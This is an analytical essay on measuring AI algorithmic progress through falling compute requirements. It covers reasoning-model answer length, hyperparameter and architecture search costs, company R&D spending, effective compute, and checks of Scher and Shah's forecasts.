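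Much of that saving comes from longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", so Ho and Berg could measure the gain from extended thinking separately. It contributed a factor of roughly 3, and answers with it used 10 to 20 times as many tokens as answers without it. The gain that remained without it, which is credited to training, was also a factor of roughly 3. But some of that gain also comes from longer answers, because even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

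The philosopher Toby Ord used the same data to compare the two Claude models at equal answer length. On MATH, the newer model's best score was 34 percentage points higher, but its lead was only 6 points at equal length. On GPQA, the lead fell from 24 points to 9. These results measure differences in score rather than savings in compute, so they don't directly contradict the even split, but they suggest that on these tests, longer answers mattered more than training.

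These figures are rough. Ho and Berg had to guess which model each reasoning model started from, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may include other improvements. Their method could also understate the gain, because later GPT models had better methods as well as more compute. The fitted curve therefore overstates the effect of compute and underestimates how much more is needed to reach a given score.

The gain also varies by task. About 10% of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken, showed little. A compute requirement based on a mathematics test will therefore be more distorted than one based on GeoBench.

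DeepSeek made two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 from the same pretrained model and gave the second, called Speciale, a weaker penalty for long answers during reinforcement learning. On GPQA, the standard version scored 82.4% with about 7,000 tokens per answer, and Speciale scored 85.7% with 16,000. Only Speciale would reach a target of 85%, even though both versions used the same pretraining compute. Speciale also trained on different data, so answer length may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI's GPT-5 also scored 85.7%, with 8,000 tokens per answer.

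### Two models with the same score

In a made-up case, model P has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens. Model Q, released a year later, has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1.6 trillion tokens. Both score 80% on a test, but Q needs much longer answers to reach that score.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per answer | Compute per answer (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
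| P | 9.6 × 10²³ | 500 | 4 × 10¹³ |
| Q | 9.6 × 10²² | 20,000 | 4 × 10¹⁴ |

With no limit on compute per answer, the training compute needed to reach 80% fell 10-fold in a year. With a limit of $10^{14}$ FLOP per answer, Q would have to stop after 5,000 tokens. If it then scores below 80%, P still has the lowest training compute of any model that reaches 80%, and the requirement hasn't fallen. The requirement therefore has a single value only for a given limit on compute per answer.

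Even if we add the compute for training and answers together, which model takes less depends on how much people use it. Q uses $8.64 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP less than P in training but $3.6 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP more for each answer, so P takes less compute overall after 2.4 billion answers.

Even the amount of compute measured for an answer depends on the unit used. By Scher's figures, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B generated about 60 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis index, while the older Qwen2.5-72B generated 8.5 million.

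| Cost of completing the index | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 8.5 million | 60 million | 7 times more |
| Operations (2 FLOP per active parameter per token) | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ | 3 times fewer |
| Price | $3.40 | $38 | 11 times more |

The newer model uses so few parameters per token that its longer answers still take fewer operations. The simple count leaves out attention, which takes more compute in long answers, so the real difference is smaller. The prices are Scher's preferred estimates from what outside providers charge, and providers' own costs may be quite different.

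### Whether training compute still stands for cost

Shah raised this problem in the exchange with Scher about the 60-fold estimate. Shah thinks the point of measuring catch-up progress is to find out what people must pay for a given benefit. Training compute used to be a good proxy for that cost, but the cost of answering with a reasoning model no longer follows the cost of training it.

Scher compared reasoning training to the arrival of the Transformer, which everyone counts as algorithmic progress, but accepted that trading training compute for test-time compute might make some comparisons improper. Scher's main defence was that, for dangerous uses, what matters is whether a model can do the task at all. In one paper Scher cites, language models produced working cyberattack code for about $24 per success, which is very little next to the harm an attack can do or the budgets of many attackers.

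Shah agreed that the cost of answers wouldn't matter if models could already do catastrophically dangerous tasks. But Shah thought models were still far from that point, and preferred to study tasks that were already economically useful, where cost matters.

Scher's argument works for a government that wants to know how much training compute could put a dangerous capability within reach. It doesn't help a company that will run a model millions of times, because each query adds to the cost of answering, while the cost of training is spread over all queries, as Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*. The $24 figure for one kind of attack also doesn't show that every dangerous task would be cheap.

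The high cost of inference may not last, though. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold per year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about 3-fold in eight months, equivalent to about 5-fold per year. At the estimated rates, a task that initially cost $50,000 would cost $500 to $2,000 two years later.

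### Fixing the answer budget

One remedy is to add a budget to the definition of the compute requirement. If $\text{score}(m,b)$ is the score model $m$ gets when it uses at most $b$ FLOP per answer, then

$$C^*(s,b,t) = \min\{\,C(m) : \text{score}(m,b) \ge s,\ \text{release date}(m) \le t\,\}$$

A larger budget can only lower this value or leave it unchanged. In the made-up case, the requirement after Q's release is $9.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP with a budget of $10^{14}$ and $9.6 \times 10^{22}$ with a budget of $10^{15}$. Researchers could report the requirement at both budgets and give a halving time for each.

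The budget should be measured in operations, because a model with 70 billion parameters uses ten times as many operations per token as one with 7 billion. Larger models don't necessarily make up for this with shorter answers. Laber and colleagues gave four kinds of simple problem, such as adding a list of numbers, to five models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The larger models solved harder problems, but the length of correct answers hardly depended on model size. An equal token budget would therefore let the larger models use far more compute.

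The budget also has to cover every attempt, so if a tester samples 100 answers and keeps the best or the most common, all 100 count. Repeated sampling lets older models use a large budget, though they may gain less from it than a reasoning model does.

The main obstacle is missing data, since developers often publish a score at only one or two reasoning settings and many keep the number of active parameters secret. Price can stand in for operations, but it also reflects hardware costs and profit margins. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the price of running a benchmark at a given score, which takes answer length into account, and found that it fell about 5- to 10-fold per year. For open models, the rate was about 3-fold per year after removing the fall in hardware prices. These figures leave out training, so they complement a training compute requirement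 but can't replace it.

In Scher's series for a score of 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, the training compute needed fell about 150-fold over 28 months, or 9-fold per year. If longer answers contributed a factor of 3 to the last record-setting model's result, as Ho and Berg's even split would suggest, a fixed budget that limited answers to their earlier length would leave a 50-fold fall, or about 5-fold per year. The factor of 3 comes from one pair of Claude models on a few tests that suit reasoning, so the true correction could be considerably smaller or larger.

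## Hyperparameter search and experiments left out of the count

Even a count that includes post-training covers only the runs that produced the published model. Developers usually train many other models first to find out what works. Hyperparameters are settings they choose before training, such as the learning rate, batch size and number of layers. Training doesn't adjust these settings, so developers find good values mostly by training a model with one combination, scoring it on held-out examples, and trying another. They may choose the combinations by hand, work through a grid, or pick them at random. Architecture search uses a program to propose network designs, which are tested in the same way.

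Some trials produce no usable model. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) describes sharp "cliffs" among the possible hyperparameter settings, beyond which training breaks down.

A model's total development compute is the sum of all this work:

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{final}} + C_{\text{trials}} + C_{\text{failed}} + C_{\text{architecture search}} = (1 + r)\,C_{\text{final}}$$

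Here $r$ is the compute used for everything before the final run, divided by the compute of the final run. For an old and a new model that reach the same score, the fall in total compute is

$$\frac{C_{\text{total, old}}}{C_{\text{total, new}}} = \frac{C_{\text{final, old}}}{C_{\text{final, new}}} \times \frac{1 + r_{\text{old}}}{1 + r_{\text{new}}}$$

Final-run compute and total compute fall by the same factor only if $r$, whatever its size, is the same for both models. If search compute rises from 5 to 50 times final-run compute while final-run compute falls 44-fold, total compute falls only $44 \times 6/51 \approx 5.2$-fold. The table spreads each fall over the seven years of the AlexNet series.

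| Search relative to the final run, old model | Search relative to the final run, new model | Fall in total compute | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 5 times | 44-fold | 15 |
| 5 times | 50 times | 5.2-fold | 35 |
| 50 times | 5 times | 374-fold | 10 |
| 5 times | None (copied recipe) | 264-fold | 10 |

### The search behind EfficientNet

EfficientNet-b0, the last record-setting model in the AlexNet series, was found by an architecture search. *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) doesn't report how much compute the search took, but it used the same set of possible designs as *MnasNet* (2018), an earlier Google paper that gives details of its search. In that search, a program proposed about 8,000 networks, trained each on ImageNet for 5 epochs, and learned to propose networks that combined high accuracy with speed on a phone. One search took 4.5 days on 64 TPUv2 devices.

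Training 8,000 networks for 5 epochs each makes 40,000 epochs. If Tan and Le's search was the same size, and its average candidate needed as many operations per image as EfficientNet-b0, the search took

$$3 \times 40{,}000 \times (0.39 \times 10^9) \times (1.28 \times 10^6) \approx 6.0 \times 10^{19}\text{ FLOP}.$$

That is 10,000 times the compute EfficientNet-b0 needed to match AlexNet, and about 225 times what AlexNet needed. When the whole search is counted in EfficientNet-b0's compute, total compute fell between 2012 and 2019 only if AlexNet's developers used over 200 times as much compute on trials as on their final run.

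Charging all of it to this one result is harsh, though. Tan and Le were looking for a network with much higher final accuracy than AlexNet's, and they scaled the design they found into seven larger networks. An eighth of the search would still be 1,250 times the run to AlexNet's score. (They also ran a small grid search to decide how to scale the design, which would count towards EfficientNet-b1 and the larger versions but not b0.)

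The search could reduce total compute only if the resulting model were trained many times. Training EfficientNet-b0 to AlexNet's accuracy takes $4.8 \times 10^{15}$ fewer FLOP than training ShuffleNet v2, the previous record-setting model, to the same accuracy. It would take about 12,500 such runs to offset the compute used in the search.

None of this undermines the long-run trend on ImageNet. *MnasNet* lists ShuffleNet v2 as a manual design, and the series ending with that network has almost the same halving time as the full series. People designing networks by hand also run trials, but nobody has published how many they run.

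### Experiments at leading companies

The best evidence for language models comes from company accounts. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Total relative to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
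| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10 times |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8 times |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4 times |

The two Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they went public, but the OpenAI figure is an estimate based on press reports. According to Epoch AI, those reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and $5 billion in all. If the accounts spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share for final runs about 8%.

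Most of the final-run cost is for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that its training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million. Even the top of all three ranges gives $1.2 billion, or 24% of the $5 billion, so it is fairly safe to conclude that most of the money went elsewhere.

These ratios compare dollars spent, and Denain and Wu warn that experiments probably use chips less fully than final runs do. If experiments performed half as many operations per dollar as final runs, OpenAI's total compute would be about 6 times that of its final runs instead of 10 times. The spending also includes basic research, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released, some of which will benefit later models. It is therefore an upper limit on what the released models took to develop and does not measure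 hyperparameter search alone.

A halving time depends on how the ratio changes, and data from three companies over roughly the same period can't show that. Two studies of environmental impact give weak evidence of the change. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) reports that developing a series of models had about 50% as much impact as training them, so the total impact was about 1.5 times that of the final runs. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which covers a longer training process, finds that counting only final runs understates the impact roughly 5-fold.

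If those two ratios applied to an old and a new model, a 10-fold fall in final-run compute would mean only a 3-fold fall in total compute. Part of the increase in the ratio comes from post-training, where developers try many candidates and the final run is small. Development took up 97.1% of the compute for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, compared with 68.5% for pretraining. With pretraining alone, the total is 3.2 times the final run, and the same 10-fold fall would mean a 4.7-fold fall in total compute. Two studies of different projects aren't enough to establish a trend, but *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* predicts that the ratio will keep rising as training gets more complicated.

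Epoch AI notes that companies kept building data centres while the growth of their largest training runs slowed, which leaves more compute for everything else. It also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. That sum includes the cost of running models for customers, and the share for experiments isn't public.

### Methods that reduce the need for search

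Hernandez and Brown point out that some innovations make models easier to train by widening the range of settings that work. These innovations reduce the number of trials and failed runs, but counting only final runs leaves out that saving. Normalisation is probably an example. Hernandez and Brown's few attempts to train a ShuffleNet without it failed, and they would have needed more runs to find starting values that worked.

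Tuning a small model and copying its settings to a large one can save far more compute, but the large model may perform poorly because the best learning rate normally changes with the size of a network. In one experiment in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best rate shifted by about a factor of 10 as the layers grew from 256 to 8,192 units wide, and the best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest.

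The remedy is to build the effect of size into the settings. The sum of $n$ independent random numbers with mean zero typically grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ keeps it in the same range for any $n$. *Tensor Programs V* works out similar corrections for each type of layer. With Adam, a common rule for updating parameters, the learning rate of the middle layers has to be inversely proportional to their width. A network 32 times wider therefore uses a rate 32 times lower in those layers, while the developer's basic setting stays the same.

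With these corrections, the researchers tuned a model of 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one of 6.7 billion, which beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model, enough for about 12 full-length runs of the small model or many more short ones. Twelve full-length trials of the large model would have taken 12 times its pretraining compute, so tuning on the small model instead cuts total development compute about 12-fold without changing the final run. The saving is smaller when the target model is small. Tuning for BERT-large, which has 350 million parameters, took about as much compute as pretraining it once.

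Mlodozeniec and colleagues extended the approach to changes in batch size and training length. They tuned a model of 50 million parameters on 1.6 billion tokens and reused the settings, without further tuning, in a run that used about 600 times as much compute. A hundred small trials would therefore take about a sixth as much compute as the large run.

They also tuned separate settings for 13 types of component instead of one setting for the whole network, and the large model then trained 1.32 times faster. A series that counts only final runs includes this speedup but omits the compute used to find the settings. The faster run saves about as much compute as 145 small trials use, so the finer search reduces total compute on the first large model only if it needs fewer than about 145 extra trials. Later models that reuse the settings get the saving with almost no extra search compute.

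### Unequal tuning

Search also affects the comparison between final runs, because a well-tuned model reaches a score with less compute than a badly tuned one. If researchers tuned one model more carefully than the other, part of the measured gain comes from the tuning rather than the method.

Hernandez and Brown describe two ways that leaving hyperparameter search and experiments out of the count made progress in the AlexNet series look slower. Only AlexNet's developers had tuned their network heavily for AlexNet's score, and the retrained AlexNet had better starting values than the original.

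Other choices favoured the newer networks. AlexNet was the only retrained network that didn't use the smoother learning-rate schedule. If that schedule had let AlexNet reach its score in 45 epochs instead of 90, the 44-fold gain would have been 22-fold and the halving time 19 months. EfficientNet's figures come from its own developers, who say they customised its training settings, whereas most of the other networks used general defaults. Hernandez and Brown think unequal tuning makes their estimate conservative, which is plausible but unproven because it isn't clear which of these effects is largest.

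Researchers have measured the problem more directly for optimisers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Many papers report that a new optimiser trains language models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW, the standard one. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that a common AdamW baseline, taken from the GPT-3 recipe, was badly tuned. Changing only the learning rate made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast.

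They then tuned AdamW and ten rivals equally, varying one setting at a time, keeping the best value, and repeating this until nothing improved. No rival was more than 1.4 times faster than the tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best rivals were only about 1.1 times faster. Giving every optimiser the same settings wouldn't have been fair either, because Lion, one of the rivals, worked best with a weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW.

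Even careful comparisons of optimisers can disagree. Wen and colleagues found that the optimiser Muon clearly beat another, Mars, while Semenov and colleagues found the reverse. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to batch size and some of it to how each team tuned the learning rate.

If the compute requirement halves every 12 months, a 2-fold error from one badly chosen learning rate is as large as a year's progress. The requirement depends only on the compute used, so it falls when someone reaches the score with less compute by tuning an old method better, but that fall doesn't show whether newer methods are better.

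### When to charge for the search

The search belongs in any estimate of the compute that the first developer of a method needed, but not in an estimate for a follower, who can copy the published recipe without repeating the search. Google may have used $6.0 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP to find EfficientNet-b0, but anyone can now train it to AlexNet's accuracy with $6.0 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP. The last row of the first table compares an original developer with a follower. Its 264-fold fall is a fair measure of how much less compute someone starting today needs to reach the score, though it combines better methods with the benefit of not having to discover them.

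The same distinction applies to teacher models, but a follower can copy settings from a good description, without access to the model. These descriptions are often incomplete. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide to training language models, criticizes published reports because they "only show what worked" and leave out the debugging and the failures. Settings may also need retuning when the follower's data differ, a limit that *Tensor Programs V* acknowledges for its own method. A realistic follower therefore has a small but nonzero $r$.

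If companies behind the leaders can skip experiments, they should use a larger share of their compute for final runs. Denain and Wu checked this with their three companies, which are too few to settle the question. MiniMax's share was 22.6% and OpenAI's was 9.6%, as predicted, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's. Excluding the final runs of MiniMax's Hailuo models also lowers its share to about 12%, although that figure is too low because the total still includes spending on Hailuo experiments.

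Followers also depend on large experiments that others have run. Epoch AI notes that testing whether a new method still works at scale often takes a lot of compute, so companies with more compute have an advantage in developing their own methods.

### Making search visible

Dodge, Card and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose reporting the expected best score as a function of the number of trials. A developer who has already run $B$ random trials can calculate it without training anything else. If $\hat P(V \le v)$ is the share of trials that scored $v$ or less, the expected best of $n$ trials is

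$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\big(\hat P(V \le v)^n - \hat P(V < v)^n\big)$$

Suppose five trials scored 70, 72, 74, 76 and 80. The average score of one trial is 74.4, and the formula estimates the expected best of two as 76.3. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average, because the formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice. Averaging the better score from each of the ten pairs of different trials corrects the bias and gives 76.8. In one of their simulations with 25 trials, the original formula ranked two text classifiers in the wrong order.

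The number of hyperparameter trials can change which method looks better. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and a convolutional network on classifying sentences by sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than 10 trials, but the network did better with more. The network needed about 16 trials to reach an expected accuracy of 39.5%, so the compute needed for that score, including tuning, would be about 16 training runs instead of one.

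Few papers gave enough detail for such a calculation. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, and none reported all the details the team recommends. For one earlier result, they estimated that random search would need about 18 days on one GPU to match the published score, but the paper reporting that result didn't mention a tuning budget.

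Contest rules can limit tuning rather than just require it to be reported. The AlgoPerf contest, which times how fast training algorithms reach fixed scores, has two sets of rules. Under the first, each algorithm gets five trials with different settings, and the fastest counts. The organisers repeat this five times and take the median. Under the second, the algorithm must choose its own settings, and any time it spends tuning counts as training time. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner was about 28% faster than the baseline under the first set of rules and about 8% faster under the second.

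Counting every tuning trial can reverse a ranking. On the seven tasks that both winners completed, the algorithm with five trials was about 24% faster than the self-tuning one. But if all five trials run for about as long as the fastest, together they use nearly four times as much compute as the self-tuning algorithm's single run.

A cap on trials can't limit the tuning that entrants do before the contest. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* reports that its baselines are based on tens of thousands of trials, and that an algorithm needs a range of settings suited to the number of trials allowed. The organisers also test each algorithm on altered versions of most of the known tasks, to discourage entrants from tuning to them. The target can also depend on tuning. Only one entry reliably reached the ResNet-50 target, and Kasimbeg and colleagues suggest that the settings used to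 establish it may have suited the network unusually well.

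## What a falling compute requirement does and does not show

Suppose a careful study finds that the compute needed to reach some score fell 10-fold in a year. Concluding that AI algorithms improve 10-fold a year takes four assumptions:

1. The score stands for capability in general, not for skill at one kind of test.
2. The compute figures include everything the models depended on.
3. The same methods save the same share of compute in much larger training runs.
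4. Repeating a result is like reaching it for the first time.

Training aimed at benchmarks weakens the assumption about scores, while teacher models, post-training and longer answers weaken the assumption about counting. The assumptions about scale and repetition matter most for predicting what the best models will do next.

### Savings at other scales

The change from LSTMs to Transformers saved more compute in larger runs, so a rate measured on small models may not hold for large ones. Mertens and colleagues have some evidence on this for recent models. Besides the regression that gave a 7.5-fold saving between early 2023 and late 2024, they ran one on major developers' models alone, then separate ones on the smaller and larger halves of those models. The compute savings calculated from their coefficients differ greatly.

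| Sample | Models | Saving between the first and last periods |
|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 7.5-fold |
| Major developers | 122 | 2.2-fold |
| Major developers, smaller half | 61 | 1.7-fold |
| Major developers, larger half | 61 | 51-fold |

The saving is far greater among large models, as one would expect if recent methods work better at scale. But the 2.2-fold and 1.7-fold savings are not statistically distinguishable from no saving, and the 51-fold figure is also uncertain. Errors in the compute figures flatten the fitted relationship between compute and score, which makes the saving look larger. These errors are probably worst for large models. Mertens and colleagues also tested directly whether the effect of compute had changed over time, and found a small increase that could be due to chance.

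Compounding a yearly rate over many years also gives implausible results. At 10-fold per year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI doubts this because the two designs are fairly similar. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold per year. At 10-fold per year, it would have fallen 10 million-fold. Faster chips may account for part of the 700-fold fall.

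### Catching up and going first

Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match a capability that some model has already shown. Frontier progress is the contribution of better methods to capabilities that no model has shown before. A falling compute requirement measures only catch-up progress, because the requirement cannot be measured until a model has reached the benchmark score.

Progress may be faster in catching up to the frontier than in advancing it. A follower can train on a leader's outputs and copy its published recipe. It also knows that the result is possible, which makes the expense easier to justify. On the other hand, if adding compute brings less and less improvement at the frontier, a better method there could replace a very large amount of compute.

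Hernandez and Brown think their method understates progress because it leaves out the gain made when a capability first appears. AlexNet did what no earlier system had done. Scaling up an older method might have matched it, but would probably have taken much more compute, and the 44-fold fall doesn't include that reduction. Similarly, they guess that a scaled-up version of DQN, an early system that learned to play Atari games, could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go as well.

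A gain of that size would change the ImageNet result substantially. If the best method of mid-2011 would have needed 1,000 times AlexNet's compute, the requirement would have fallen 44,000-fold by 2019, halving about every 6 months instead of every 15.

Nobody ran the older systems at that scale, so the 1,000-fold figure is a guess. Choosing a worse starting point can also make the factor as large as one likes, since almost any method is astronomically more efficient than trying every possible answer. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that such numbers may not mean much and recommend looking at the whole curve relating performance to compute. Their argument establishes that the 44-fold fall omits a real gain, but it can't show how large that gain was.

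### Effective compute

To measure the combined effect of better methods and larger budgets, researchers use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference year. Hernandez and Brown imagine scaling up the models of 2012 until they match those of 2018, with more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, but no new ideas. They define the gain as the compute this would take divided by the compute the 2018 models needed.

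They estimate the growth in effective compute for the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 as

$$300{,}000 \times 25 = 7.5\text{ million}$$

OpenAI had earlier estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 300,000. By 2018, ShuffleNet v2 needed 25 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same benchmark score.

The multiplication assumes that a saving measured on an image classifier at AlexNet's score also applies to systems such as AlphaZero and OpenAI Five, which had much larger training runs. Hernandez and Brown think the 25-fold estimate is more likely too low than too high. Training efficiency in translation improved about 60-fold in three years, and in Go and Dota 2 it had already improved so fast that further gains of 3-fold and 5-fold, respectively, over five years would put them ahead of image recognition. Hernandez and Brown also suggest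 that new capabilities might represent a further gain of 100-fold or more.

The 300,000-fold increase in compute is about 18 doublings, and the 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency is about 4.6, so algorithms supplied a fifth of the growth measured in doublings. An additional 100-fold algorithmic gain would raise that share to nearly two fifths. The combined 7.5-million-fold increase therefore doesn't show whether better algorithms or better hardware contributed more, and Hernandez and Brown say they are unsure.

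As Epoch AI points out, multiplying training compute by the efficiency gain doesn't work when the gain comes from distillation. Suppose the largest model so far took $10^{25}$ FLOP to train, and a student distilled from it matches it with $10^{24}$. Effective compute would suggest that spending $10^{25}$ FLOP on the student's method gives a model as good as one that took $10^{26}$. But that would require a teacher that good, and none exists. The 10-fold saving therefore helps other developers match the leading model but doesn't help the leader train a better one.

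Forecasts of advanced AI are sensitive to this number. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimates when developers will have enough effective compute to match human abilities, originally gave a median date of around 2050. Scott Alexander argued that this may have been over a decade too late because Cotra underestimated progress in software.

### What made the best models better

Mertens and colleagues find that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. The share is 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of their first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model of their last. A single model's share is hard to interpret because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero to measure it from, so the change between two models is clearer.

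The table splits that change into four parts, in log-odds. A score of $p$ has log-odds of $\ln(p/(1-p))$, so a gain of 1 multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by about 2.7. The last column shows the split for the two models compared to get the 50-fold fall in the compute needed to score 15%.

| Source of the change | Best model: Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Least compute for 15%: Flan-UL2 (16.6%) to Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
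|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Differences between developers | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Features of the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, the growth in compute alone would have produced more than the entire gain. Below the frontier, shared progress and the developer's own methods made up for a 50-fold cut in compute. Shared progress adds 0.7 in both columns, but it looks small at the frontier because compute there grew about 5,000-fold.

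Multiplying 5,000 by 7.5 gives a 37,500-fold rise in effective compute, and shared progress accounts for about a fifth of the doublings. That share is close to the one in Hernandez and Brown's product, although the two studies measure the gain differently. The 7.5-fold gain took roughly 20 months, which is about 3.5-fold per year, while the compute requirement at 15% fell about 6-fold per year.

Compute efficiency varies widely even within one company. After adjusting for release date, a developer's models at the 90th percentile got 41 times more out of their compute than those at the 10th. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the gap was 186-fold, and shared progress was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold.

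If the outside estimate of GPT-4.5's compute is ten times too high, compute contributes about 2.1 instead of 2.9, which is still most of the gain. When Mertens and colleagues excluded such estimates, DeepSeek-V3 was the best remaining model in the last period. They put its compute at $10^{25.8}$ FLOP and again attributed the largest share of the gain to compute.

That check seems to contain an error. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and has 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them on each token. The figure of $10^{25.8}$ FLOP is what the $6ND$ rule gives for all 671 billion. Using the active parameters gives $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, only about four times as much as Llama 2 70B. With the published slope, compute then contributes about 0.5 to a gain of 1.8, instead of 1.5, so most of the improvement must have come from elsewhere. DeepSeek was catching up with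 OpenAI at the time, so this doesn't show that the leaders relied less on compute, but the evidence for the 80 to 90% figure is weaker than the check suggests.

Even a correct split between compute and methods would credit compute with some gains that depended on better methods. Nearly all the models in the sample are Transformers, and an LSTM given 5,000 times as much compute would probably have improved much less. If growth in compute slows, Mertens and colleagues expect frontier progress to slow too, and companies without large amounts of compute to fall behind.

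### An overall rate

Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI is that the compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark score falls 10-fold per year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Over three years, the ends of that interval compound to 8-fold and 125,000-fold falls.

The interval is wide because the underlying estimates rely on scarce data and doubtful assumptions, and largely leave out post-training. The main published rate for post-training is Anthropic's 3-fold per year, which Anthropic calls informal and gives no reasoning for. Ho adds that the 10-fold figure might change from one day to the next.

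Ho's main argument for a rate of at least several-fold per year is that different approaches agree on it. This is reasonable, but most of the approaches use the same public data on many of the same models, so they are less independent than they look. They also mostly measure catch-up, so applying the 10-fold figure to the frontier requires assuming that the catch-up and frontier rates are similar.

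### Two forecasts that have come due

Scher and Shah's forecasts of the least compute needed to score 65 on the Artificial Analysis index came due on 29 September 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had passed that score a year earlier with an estimated $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

The old score of 65 no longer has a fixed meaning, because Artificial Analysis has changed the tests several times. Version 4.0 replaced three tests that the best models had largely mastered, and the top score at its launch was 51. Later versions were even harder. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scores 43 on version 4.0 (Doubleword, *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B*), 32 on version 4.1.1 (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.6 35B A3B vs MiMo-V2-Flash*) and 19 on version 4.3 (Artificial Analysis, *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs Qwen3.6 35B A3B*).

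One way to convert the target is to use DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score on version 4.0, which Design for Online's *DeepSeek* gives as 32.9. A stricter choice is the finished DeepSeek-V3.2's score of 42, ten points below the V4 Pro model that Artificial Analysis (2026) tested in April. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B exceeded both scores and was released on 16 April 2026, more than five months before the deadline.

Alibaba doesn't seem to have published how many tokens the model trained on. It uses 3 billion parameters per token, so with 36 trillion tokens, as for Qwen3, pretraining would have taken

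$$6 \times (3 \times 10^9) \times (3.6 \times 10^{13}) \approx 6.5 \times 10^{23}\text{ FLOP}$$

| Forecast or estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Fall from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Tokens Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher's central forecast | 1.9 × 10²³ | 20-fold | 11 trillion |
| Shah's central forecast | 3 × 10²³ | 13-fold | 17 trillion |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, assuming Qwen3's token count | 6.5 × 10²³ | 6-fold | 36 trillion |
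| Top of Shah's 80% interval | 10²⁴ | 4-fold | 56 trillion |
| Top of Scher's 80% interval | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 2-fold | 106 trillion |

On this estimate, the result falls inside both intervals but above both central forecasts. Counting post-training compute would raise the estimate somewhat. Many small models came out that year, so one may have reached the score with less compute, which would bring the result closer to the forecasts. The forecasts were probably about right in scale, but we can't tell from this evidence which was closer.

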